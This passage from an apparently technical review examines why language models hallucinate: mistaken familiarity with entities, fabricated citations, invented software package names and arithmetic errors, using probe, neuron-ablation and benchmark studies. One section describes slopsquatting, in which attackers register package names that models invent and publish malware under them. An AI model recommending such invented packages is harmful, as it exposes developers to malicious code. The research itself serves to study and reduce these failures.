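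Current commercial models have similar problems. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models had to reply with only a name. Many errors occurred even when the model could correctly answer separate questions about the relevant facts.

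One example from Hu and colleagues describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may choose Einstein because training text so often links him with relativity. Hu and colleagues derive a formula in which the model chooses the candidate with the more frequent association if that association is common enough. But the derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt, including the word "not", doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. The formula describes what happens when a model doesn't use the deciding fact, but doesn't explain why this happens on some questions and not others.

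For Obama, then, familiarity could remove the obstacle to answering, while competition between "Chicago" and "Honolulu" would determine the answer. Lowering the familiarity signal might make the model abstain, but it would also abstain from questions about Obama that it can answer correctly.

### Evidence that models encode truthfulness

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) defend the view that activations do reveal whether an answer is true. They trained probes on the answers of 12 models to four sets of factual questions, then blocked attention to the key words of each question. For some answers the probe's prediction changed, which shows that it had depended on information from the question. For others the prediction stayed the same, and it usually also stayed the same when the probe's input came from the answer alone. The first pattern was more common with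 popular entities and correct answers, and the second with obscure entities.

On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, an ordinary probe reached an AUROC of 0.887 for Llama-3-8B. This seems to contradict Cheang and colleagues, but Luo and colleagues do not report associated and unassociated errors separately. If one detector faces both kinds, its overall AUROC is the average of its scores on each, weighted by how common they are. With the mix of errors that Cheang and colleagues found in LLaMA and their best scores, it would be:

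0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 ≈ 0.89

The close match is partly luck, because the questions and probes differed, but it shows that a method can score high overall and still detect associated errors poorly. Luo and colleagues' best method raised the overall score to 0.940. With the same mix of errors, a method that detected every unassociated error could reach that score with only about 0.63 on associated errors.

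Their probes may also have an advantage because they read the answer. Brzezinka likewise found that detectors applied after the model answered predicted errors better on average than familiarity probes applied before. A signal that appears only after the model has written "Chicago" could help it correct the claim, but comes too late to affect whether it answers.

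## Do fabricated citations come from mistaken familiarity?

Mistaken familiarity may explain why a model that can't recall a paper still answers a request to name one, but not how it comes up with a title, authors and a year, or why it presents them as real. The evidence for the first claim comes mainly from one case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he didn't co-write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote their study, the model apologised and replied that it could not confidently name one.

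The Batson reply came from almost the same circuit as the reply about Michael Batkin. Assistant features and two features for unknown names activated the can't-answer features, and none of the known-answer features from the Michael Jordan prompt was active. When Lindsey and colleagues switched on those known-answer features, the can't-answer and unknown-name features weakened and the model made up an answer, with larger effects at stronger activation.

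In the Karpathy case, several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active without any intervention, though more weakly than for Jordan. They inhibited the unknown-name and can't-answer features. When Lindsey and colleagues substantially suppressed the known-answer and known-entity features, the other two groups became more active, and the model eventually declined to name a paper.

Claim 4 predicts this result, but the experiment tests only half of the claim. Lindsey and colleagues showed that the familiarity features helped the model answer, but not that the model lacked the fact. Karpathy has written papers, and the model might have named one correctly if the question had been worded differently. Suppressing known-answer features had also made the model hesitate over Jordan's sport, which it knew. The model's return to abstaining therefore shows that these features affect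 whether it answers, but not that they were active by mistake.

### Names in the prompt and titles in the answer

Karpathy's name was in the prompt, so the model processed it before choosing the first word of its reply. A familiarity signal at the name can affect whether the model starts to answer, but it can't be used to check a title, author list, year or identifier that the model generates later.

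In principle, a second check could happen after the model writes a title, because the title's tokens become part of its input and could activate another familiarity signal. This check would still miss the Karpathy error, because the model presumably recognises such a famous title and the mistake is in linking it to the wrong author. An invented title might fail the check, but the model would already have written it and would have to retract it.

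Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, had each model list 1,000 titles of computer science papers and books, then asked it three times, in separate sessions, who wrote each one. The answers tended to agree more for real titles than for invented ones. For GPT-4, which had invented 46.8% of its titles, this agreement separated real from invented titles with an AUROC of 0.878. Asking directly whether the title existed worked about as well. GPT-4 could therefore often tell real titles from those it had invented, but it had listed the invented ones anyway.

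The method failed when an invented title resembled a famous one. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and attributed it all three times to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote *Introduction to Operations Research*. This could be mistaken familiarity with a title the model itself generated, a case the Haiku circuit does not cover.

Models fabricate almost no citations when the prompt supplies the references. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose about ten references from records in the prompt. At most 1.2% of any model's citations matched none of those records, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.09%.

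### How often current models fabricate references

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% had a title that matched no paper in any of four bibliographic indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the newest from May, the share was 35.3%.

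Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to supply a reference in 52.1% of its responses. When it did supply one, 21.3% were fabricated. The tasks differ, but that is still far above the 0.09% for choosing among supplied records. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the time, and every other model declined less than 3% of the time, even though these models often had no real reference to give.

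The newest models did much better on a legal task. *NitiBench+* (2026) counted how often models cited nonexistent sections of Thai law from memory. Claude Fable 5.2 did so once in 4,940 citations and Gemini 4 Argon once in 3,692. Newer models may fabricate less, but this test is also easier to pass. If a law has 300 sections, any section number up to 300 exists, whereas an invented paper title will almost never match a real one. Most of the nonexistent citations across all 33 models named a law that doesn't exist, and most of those came from two Nemotron 3 Nano models.

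### Which parts of a reference go wrong

A model can get part of a reference right and invent the rest. When the models Topaz and colleagues tested gave the title and a working identifier of a real paper, the journal was correct 97% of the time, the year 96%, and the author list only 52%. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and the other names were invented.

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern after asking GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 described papers that don't exist. The references to real papers were more accurate when those papers had more citations. The correlation between the logarithm of the citation count and the similarity of the generated reference to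 the true one was 0.75.

Accuracy for titles and first authors rose steadily with citation count, but accuracy for coauthors and journals began to rise only at around 1,000 citations. Niimi suggests this is because titles and first authors appear in many kinds of text, while coauthors and journals rarely appear outside reference lists. This fits a graded form of familiarity, in which a model can recognise a paper but lack some of the facts about it.

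Heavy exposure didn't prevent every error, though. One reference paired the author list of "Generative adversarial networks", a paper with 19,612 citations, with the invented title "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Niimi attributes this to interference between similar, well-known records. The error resembles an associated hallucination, since the model seems to have combined strong memories wrongly.

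Niimi also reports that the accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count and suggests that the model guesses the year from the topic. A simpler explanation is that the prompt influenced the year, since it specified recent papers and used 2023 as the example year. All four errors that Niimi analyses in detail are dated 2023.

### Neurons linked to errors in each field

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, looked inside a model for the source of these errors. They first collected 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics from nine open models in the Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonlight families. They checked each field of each reference against the OpenAlex database and, if the result was unclear, used a language model with web search. Two experts reviewed a sample of the resulting labels and agreed with 93% of them.

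The table shows the share of correct fields when the prompt asked for 15 references, and how well probes detected errors in Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers.

| Field | Correct in Qwen2.5-32B | Correct, range across nine models | Probe AUROC by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 13.1% | 3.4–13.3% | 0.892 at layer 8, rising to 0.935 at layer 46 |
| Title | 40.2% | 10.9–40.2% | highest at layer 64, 0.888 |
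| Year | 40.6% | 21.5–40.6% | 0.830 at layer 2, falling to 0.790 by layer 62 |
| Venue | 38.6% | 12.5–38.6% | about 0.824 throughout |
| DOI (identifier) | 53.5% | 6.4–53.5% | about 0.878 throughout |

No model got every field right in more than 8% of references. The first two references in a list were more accurate than the later ones, perhaps because the models started with the papers they could recall best. The citation style made no measurable difference.

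Each probe read the activations at the tokens of one field, after the model had generated the whole reference. In the transfer test, the probes had AUROCs of 0.812 to 0.922 on their own fields, but 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields, which is close to chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5-32B represents errors in different fields separately. If every probe had been detecting the model's familiarity with the paper as a whole, the probes should have transferred better.

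The probes may have failed to transfer partly because the fields look different. A probe trained on people's names may not work on digits even if the model has some general signal for fabrication. The year probe worked best at layer 2, where the model has done little processing, so it may have relied mostly on which year the model had written. Transfer between fields was noticeably better in Mistral-Small-24B, so the separation between fields also depends on the model.

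Chen and colleagues next looked for individual MLP neurons that predicted errors. They measured how large a neuron's contribution was relative to the output of its layer's MLP:

contribution = |a| · ‖w‖ / ‖y‖

Here *a* is the neuron's activation, *w* is the vector it writes when active, and *y* is the MLP's total output. They resampled the data and kept neurons that repeatedly predicted errors in a citation field and whose larger contributions went with more errors. This left between 30 neurons (for the DOI) and 224 (for the title) out of about 1.77 million.

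They then switched these neurons off or multiplied their activations by four while the model generated new references. Each figure below is the accuracy of the field whose neurons they changed.

| Field | No change | Neurons off | Neurons at 4× | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
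| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Amplifying the neurons increased errors in every field. Switching them off improved titles and authors, barely changed the DOI, and made years and venues slightly worse. Each setting covered only about 100 references, so a gain of six percentage points is about six references. Chen and colleagues emphasise that switching off the chosen neurons did better than switching off random ones in four of the five fields. But switching off random neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points, a surprisingly large effect for so few neurons, so the control was easy to beat.

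The neurons are also less specific to one citation field than their names suggest. Amplifying the title neurons reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, which looks like general damage to recall. The DOI neurons were more selective: amplifying them made DOIs less accurate but years and venues more accurate. These results make it plausible that certain neurons contribute to certain citation errors. But Chen and colleagues did not test whether the neurons respond to how familiar a paper is, so the neurons could belong to a different mechanism from the one in Haiku.

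### Can activations reveal that a citation is fake?

Naboulsi tested whether a general signal for truth would expose fabricated citations in Tülu-3-8B, an open model built on Llama 3.1. Naboulsi preregistered the hypotheses and analyses before querying any model. The study's 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine, and were split equally among well-known works, obscure but real ones, and things that don't exist.

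Naboulsi trained the first probe to separate true from false statements. Naboulsi made the 4,026 training statements from TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, by turning each question into one true and one false statement. At layer 14, the probe separated held-out statements with an AUROC of 0.947. Naboulsi then averaged the activations over the tokens of each citation in a set of 4,587 that Tülu-3-8B had generated, and applied the probe to these averages. Of the citations, 2,363 were fabricated and 2,224 were real.

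The probe scored 0.434, no better than probes trained on shuffled labels, which ranged from 0.398 to 0.625. Choosing another layer did not help, since none scored above 0.528. So a probe that detects false statements about science does not necessarily detect fake references.

A probe trained on about half of the citations did much better. It scored 0.886 on citations from different questions and 0.895 on the 1,461 held-out citations from questions about obscure or nonexistent works. To check whether this probe was just detecting hard questions, Naboulsi trained a second probe to predict how readily the base model would cite anything in response to a question. That second probe scored only 0.530 on the same hard cases. This measure of difficulty is crude because it uses four answers per question.

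Tülu-3-8B's activations thus contain information about whether a citation is real by the time the model has written it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* also trained its probes partly on answers to prompts that asked for references. Neither result shows that the signal is familiarity. Naboulsi's probe could have gained some of its score by distinguishing court cases from journal articles, if the model fabricated one more often than the other. The labels are also imperfect, since the automated checks caught 78% of the fabricated citations in a sample of 150 that Naboulsi labelled by hand.

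The failure of the first probe doesn't count against the familiarity explanation either, because false statements can be entirely about familiar things. A more relevant test would be to train a probe on real and invented titles supplied in prompts, then apply it to titles that the model writes itself.

### Does post-training encourage fabrication?

For questions about obscure real works, Naboulsi estimated that the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Across all the questions, asking post-trained models for at least two academic citations raised this share from 34% to 74%. Asking for an equally long answer without mentioning citations raised it only to 45%, so length is not the main cause of the increase.

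In the three original base models, asking for citations had the opposite effect, lowering the average fabrication rate from 9% to under 1%. The rate fell because these models seldom cited anything, not because they were more careful. The base version of OLMo-2 gave a citation in 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final version. Qwen2.5-72B, a fourth base model that Naboulsi added later, fabricated more when asked for citations, as the post-trained models did.

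Chen and colleagues used an output format that required every model to give references. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-30B were then about equally accurate, getting 32.5% and 34.4% of titles right in lists of 15. Post-training may therefore increase fabrication mainly by making models more likely to cite, without making their recall much worse.

*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) reports a similar change between generations of open models. The 2026 versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen cited far more than the 2025 versions and gave more fabricated references per response. The paper conjectures that training with search tools teaches models to cite routinely, and that they keep doing so when they have no search tool. This habit would produce fabricated references even when a model doesn't mistakenly recognise a name.

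To test whether a reward that ignores whether cited works exist could favour fabrication, Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations. It scored the post-trained model's answer higher in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so it was mostly rewarding quantity. However, most of the rise in fabrication had already occurred by the end of supervised finetuning, which trains on example answers, before the stages that optimise for preferences or rewards. Plain instruction-following explains this timing at least as well as rewards do, so rewards have not been shown to cause the rise.

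The models also cited less often when the prompt told them that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The share of answers with citations fell from 68% to 32%.

### How much familiarity can explain

The entity-recognition explanation applies most directly to questions that name someone the model recognises, like the one about Karpathy. Many requests for references, including those in the studies by Topaz, Chen and Niimi, name no author. The explanation could still apply if a familiar topic, such as graph neural networks, suppressed the can't-answer features even though the model remembered few papers about it. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesise that familiar topics can do this, but every case they tested depended on a person's name.

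Even if mistaken familiarity were common, it would explain only why the model starts to answer. The fabricated details need a separate explanation, in which the model recalls some fields, guesses others and sometimes merges similar papers. It is also unclear why the model keeps an invented title when its activations contain signs that the citation is fake. Researchers could investigate this by strengthening those signs just after the title and checking whether the model withdraws it. That would not help in the Karpathy case, where the title was real and the model would have had to check who wrote the paper.

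## Does the explanation fit invented software packages?

Mistaken familiarity could explain some invented packages, especially those whose names belong to something real outside the package registry. It is a weaker explanation for the many names that look newly assembled. No published study seems to have measured a familiarity signal on package names.

A package is a bundle of reusable code that developers download from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Developers install a package by typing its exact name, as in "pip install requests". The name used in code can be different. For example, a program that uses opencv-python contains the line "import cv2".

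A model writes a package name token by token and can't check the registry unless it has a search tool. In an example from *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B recommended Python packages for working with tools from ECMWF, a European weather-forecasting centre. It listed the real packages cffi and iris, but also "ecmwfr", which is not on PyPI.

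Installing a nonexistent package normally just produces an error, but an attacker can register the name first and publish malware under it. This is called slopsquatting, a term that *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion* (Nesbitt, 2025) traces to a conversation in April 2025. The attack is easy to prepare because anyone with an email address can register a package and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. *1st April 2024* (Willison, 2024) describes an early test in which the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package as "huggingface-cli", a name that models had repeatedly invented. It was downloaded 30,000 times in three months.

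### How often models invent packages

The standard baseline comes from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which used 16 models to generate 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples. Of the 2.23 million packages the models recommended, 19.7% did not exist, and these included 205,474 distinct names. The average rate of invented packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

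In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. The table shows the share of package mentions that referred to a nonexistent package.

| Model | Overall | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
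| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% |

These figures come from a November 2026 revision, in which Churilov checked every name against the live registries. The original rates, 4.6 to 6.1%, were too high mainly because they included correct import statements as invented packages when the import name differed from the package name.

DeepSeek V3.2, the only model of the five with open weights, no longer stands out. But the best commercial rate is no better than the 3.6% GPT-4 Turbo had in the earlier study. The comparison is approximate because Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model which packages its code needed, whereas Churilov took names only from the code and install commands. The newer models may also have seen the prompts in training, which would lower their rates. Models now invent more package names in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the earlier result.

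Many invented package names recur. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated 500 prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names reappeared every time, while 39% never reappeared. Churilov found 104 names that all five newer models had invented. Someone registered 25 of the study's 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of those packages carried malware.

### Requests that no code can satisfy

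In both studies, the models came up with the names themselves. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) instead puts nonexistent names in the prompt, where a familiarity signal could affect the reply from the start, as with Michael Batkin. Its benchmark has 270 coding requests that nobody could satisfy as written. Some name a package that does not exist, and others ask for a mathematically impossible algorithm or set contradictory requirements.

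Dasu and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. In 54% of cases the models wrote ungrounded code, which relies on something that doesn't exist or can't work. In 31% they said the request could not be met, which the researchers call a refusal. The remaining 15% were other grounded answers, such as replacing a misspelled package name with the right one. The models also received 91 similar requests that could be met, and wrongly refused only one of 1,547 times, so they were not overly cautious.

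Larger models did better, but much more so on impossible tasks than on nonexistent names. The table shows how often they wrote ungrounded code.

| Model size | Impossible or contradictory tasks | Nonexistent packages and features | npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32B | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B and above | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The models up to 32B ran with compressed weights, which may have exaggerated the effect of size. Gpt-oss 20B and 120B make a cleaner comparison because they share a training recipe. The larger model wrote ungrounded code for 26% of the impossible tasks and the smaller for 30%, but the larger was no better on nonexistent packages and features (80%, compared with 79% for the smaller). The main exception to the pattern was MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model with a rate of only 31% on nonexistent packages and features. It sometimes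 used its whole output limit on reasoning and never answered.

A model that usually chooses real packages can still fail to question a nonexistent one that a user supplies. DeepSeek V3.2 invented fewer than 5% of the packages it mentioned in Churilov's study, but it wrote code for all 22 nonexistent npm and Rust packages that Dasu and colleagues named.

### Familiar names or new combinations?

If mistaken familiarity causes models to invent packages, an invented name should activate known-entity features much as a real one does, and the model should say that the package exists when asked. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether packages existed, using both real names and names the models had invented. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek were each right more than 75% of the time, while CodeLlama said that most of the packages existed, whether they were real or invented.

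False familiarity therefore fits CodeLlama better than the other models. But the test gave each model a complete name and an explicit question, and a model has neither while it is choosing a name. It may be able to detect an invented name only after writing it, as with GPT-4's invented book titles.

Resemblance to real names is also weak evidence. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 54 are one edit away from a registered package. But PyPI alone has about 857,000 names, so an invented name can easily be close to one that the model has never seen. In the benchmark, misspelled names of real packages led to ungrounded code in only 14% of cases, compared with 94% for correctly spelled but fictional npm names. Models may detect the misspellings, but they could also pass by writing the usual spelling by default.

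Another possibility is that models assemble names from common parts. This should produce plausible new combinations, many of which appear only once. One of Churilov's examples fits this well: Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that used an invented package, "@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger", alongside a real one with a similar name, "@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http". According to The Decoder, 38% of the invented names in the original study resembled real packages, 13% were typos and the rest were pure invention. Of the distinct invented names, 81% were each produced by only one model, as we would expect if models combine parts in their own ways.

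Spracklen explains in Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* that a model building a package name one token at a time may reach a point where no continuation would give a valid name. A familiarity signal that depends on the whole name would come too late to prevent this.

The repeated names show that many inventions are not random slips. A name that a model writes with a probability of 90% appears in all ten runs only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so the names that came back every time must mostly have had probabilities well above 90%. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) likewise found that always choosing the most probable token lowered the rate for Python only from 24.7% to 19.3%. These results are consistent with assembly, which can produce the same name every time if each part strongly predicts the next.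 Repetition across models could come from shared naming conventions or shared training text.

### Names borrowed from something real

A model may also reproduce the name of a real package from the wrong programming language. Aikido's *Slopsquatting* reports that 8.7% of invented Python package names matched real JavaScript packages. Some of these matches could be coincidences, since npm had about nine times as many packages as PyPI at the time of the original study.

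Individual cases are more persuasive. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, describe how a model may recommend "google-protobuf" for Python because of spurious correlations in its training data. The model could have taken the name from the real Python import path, "google.protobuf", or from a real npm package called "google-protobuf". Similarly, "ecmwfr" is a real R package, and "huggingface-cli" is a real command-line tool. Churilov suggests that tutorials that call a package by its module name or an informal name could lead several models to the same mistake.

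These cases fit claim 4 best. The model is familiar with a real tool or package but lacks one fact about it, which is what to type to install it in this language. The familiarity would be correct, and features for the real tool or package should be active. Help Net Security's *Package hallucination* reports that deleted packages were a negligible source of the errors.

### Does coding discourage abstention?

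The model may instead detect that a name is unfamiliar and write the code anyway, because coding prompts in training nearly always had a solution. In that case, the unknown-name features should be active but not raise the can't-answer features enough to stop the model from writing code. Small changes that make a request sound less routine might then make the model more likely to decline.

The effect of wording fits this account. In the benchmark, models wrote ungrounded code for 64% of requests framed as internal documentation and 43% of those in which the user was learning the language. Each request had only one framing, so the two groups contained different requests. The 95% interval for the gap between documentation and more personal questions runs from 8 to 34 percentage points.

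Some replies warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then supplied the code anyway. Based on the published percentages, this happened in about 13% of the ungrounded replies that installed, imported or called something nonexistent, compared with about 25% of replies whose code could run but came with a false claim about what it did. So models seldom gave any sign of noticing an invented package, although the automatic labels for warnings were only moderately reliable.

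A general reluctance to decline coding requests also can't explain why the largest models handled impossible tasks so much better than invented npm and Rust packages. In a small test in *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B even declined six of ten requests designed to elicit invented packages.

Package names may be a special case because unfamiliarity is poor evidence that a package doesn't exist. The npm registry has about 4.2 million packages, and a model's training data presumably contains little about most of them. When a user names an unfamiliar package, it is reasonable to assume that the package exists. But this doesn't justify inventing its functions and options. A model with a working familiarity signal could instead respond that it lacks the information to use the package.

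### Evidence from inside models

The closest internal study is the one by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, who edited DeepSeekCoder, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to make them recommend fewer invented packages. They calculated a risk score from the logits at the start of the answer:

R = LSE(z_invented) − λ LSE(z_real)

Here *z*_invented and *z*_real are the logits of tokens from invented and real package names, *λ* is a weight, and LSE combines each group into one number that depends mostly on the group's highest logits. They found the five weight matrices that most affected this score and trained small additions to them. On new prompts chosen because they often led to invented package names, the share of nonexistent packages fell from 44% to 15%.

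The score measures which names the model is inclined to begin before it has written any of them, so this result does not show that they had found a familiarity signal. Editing randomly chosen matrices also lowered the share to about 22%, so most of the improvement did not depend on finding the right matrices. The benefit was also much smaller when the models wrote code, with the share falling by only 13% in relative terms. A general improvement in recognising real packages should have carried over better.

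Two other studies examine models' internal activity, but neither compares that activity on familiar and unfamiliar packages. *From Observation to Explanation* (2026) uses activation patching to look for the source of invented attribute names in code, and *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025) uses internal activity to predict whether code is correct.

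A direct test would start with a chat model that sometimes declines such requests, such as Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers would train a familiarity probe on packages whose purpose and functions the model can describe and on obscure real packages it knows nothing about, matched for length and token rarity. They would then apply it to names that the model repeatedly invents and to new names made from the same parts. The four explanations predict different results:

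| Explanation | Familiarity score of repeatedly invented names | Other expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken familiarity | Close to that of known packages | Lowering the score makes the model decline |
| Assembly from parts | Close to that of the new names | The error begins before the name is complete |
| Borrowed names | High | Features for the real tool or other language are active |
| Little abstention in coding | Low | The model declines when asked about the same package outside a coding task |

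The researchers would have to run the test both on package names given in the prompt and on names the model writes itself. For names in the prompt, they would lower the familiarity signal within its natural range and check whether the model stops inventing functions for nonexistent packages while still using the real packages it knows. For names the model writes, they would also need to measure the signal after each token to see whether it gives any warning before the model is committed to a nonexistent name.

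## Are arithmetic errors failures of knowledge or of computation?

Most of the arithmetic errors that researchers have studied inside language models look like failures of computation. The models had learned the facts they needed, such as 6 + 9 = 15, and in some cases their activations contained the right answer when they wrote a wrong one. The entity-recognition explanation doesn't cover such errors, because a model can recognise every part of a sum and still get it wrong.

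Both numbers in 36 + 59 presumably appear many times in a model's training text, so any familiarity signal for them should be strong. The sum itself may appear there too, since there are only 10,000 ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 99. But there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any training text could contain. A model that adds ten-digit numbers correctly must therefore be computing the answers, whereas a person's birthplace can't be computed from their name.

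Missing knowledge and failed computation should look different inside a model. If the model lacks a fact, the right answer should not be recoverable from its activations. After a failed computation, the activations should contain at least some of the information needed for the answer, and correcting one step should repair it. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because computing a sum also relies on memorised facts.

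### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and found two paths that work in parallel:

1. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92.
2. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 activates a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

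The two paths combine to give 95. The second path works like a lookup table, since the model has memorised how one-digit numbers add up, as many people do. (When asked how it had got 95, Haiku instead described the school method of carrying the one.)

Errors in the two paths would cause different kinds of wrong answer. The following figures are illustrative, not results from Haiku. In them, the model is assumed to pick the number closest to its estimate among those with the right last digit.

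| Estimated size | Last digit | Answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 92 | 5 | 95 | none |
| near 82 | 5 | 85 | 10 too low |
| near 92 | 4 | 94 | 1 too low |

Lindsey and colleagues caused a computational error in Haiku by replacing one of its addition features with another. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text with no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 years to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Haiku predicted 1998, changing only the last digit. The example also shows that the feature responds to a need to add these digits rather than to a familiar sum.

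*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports naturally occurring errors of the first kind in GPT-J, an older model. When GPT-J got a two-digit addition wrong, its answer was 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time, so the last digit was right in nearly three quarters of the errors. Failed carrying did not explain the answers that were 10 too low, because they were no more likely when the last digits added up to more than ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the errors arise when the model turns the computed sum into an output token, a step where it also gives high scores to numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer. GPT-J may not use the same two paths as Haiku.

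### Many heuristics or rotating numbers?

There are two main accounts of how open models do arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. Each heuristic is a simple rule in a single MLP neuron. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all answers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. No single neuron identifies 158 as the answer, but together their small contributions favour it.

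Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching off neurons. Switching off all the neurons for one type of heuristic lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems where that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. In a second test, they used each problem's numbers to work out which heuristics should apply, then switched off only the neurons for those heuristics. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply.

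"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong, looking at its heuristic neurons, each of which applies a simple rule to certain problems. On average, more of these neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, but they gave slightly less total support to the right answer. Some did not respond to a problem they should have covered, or only weakly promoted the correct token. With so few problems and such a small difference, this is tentative evidence that the model fails in applying its rules, not because it lacks them.

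Kantamneni and Tegmark propose instead that models place each number on several circles and add by rotating. They describe the activation for a number *a* with a straight-line term and a pair of coordinates for each circle:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Counting upward returns to the same point on a circle every *T* steps. On the circle with *T* = 10, each step is 36°, so 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180° and gives a last digit of 5. On the circle with *T* = 100, each step is 3.6°, and the angles of 129.6° and 212.4° add up to 342°, which gives 95. The *T* = 100 circle is almost enough to identify the answer by itself, but 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise could confuse them. The *T* = 10 circle separates them by 36°. Adding the straight-line term makes the shape a helix.

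The circles may be there because a line alone is too imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a nearly perfect straight line to GPT-J's number representations and tried to add along it. For sums up to 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J |
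| Problems | Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division | Mainly addition of numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Main interventions | Replacing components with their average activity; switching off neurons | Replacing activations with values from the fitted helix |
| Share explained | Chosen components keep 96% of performance in Llama 3 8B; 91% of its most important neurons match a heuristic | In GPT-J, the helix restores 86% as much support for the answer as the real activation; fitted neurons give about 75% of the performance of real ones |

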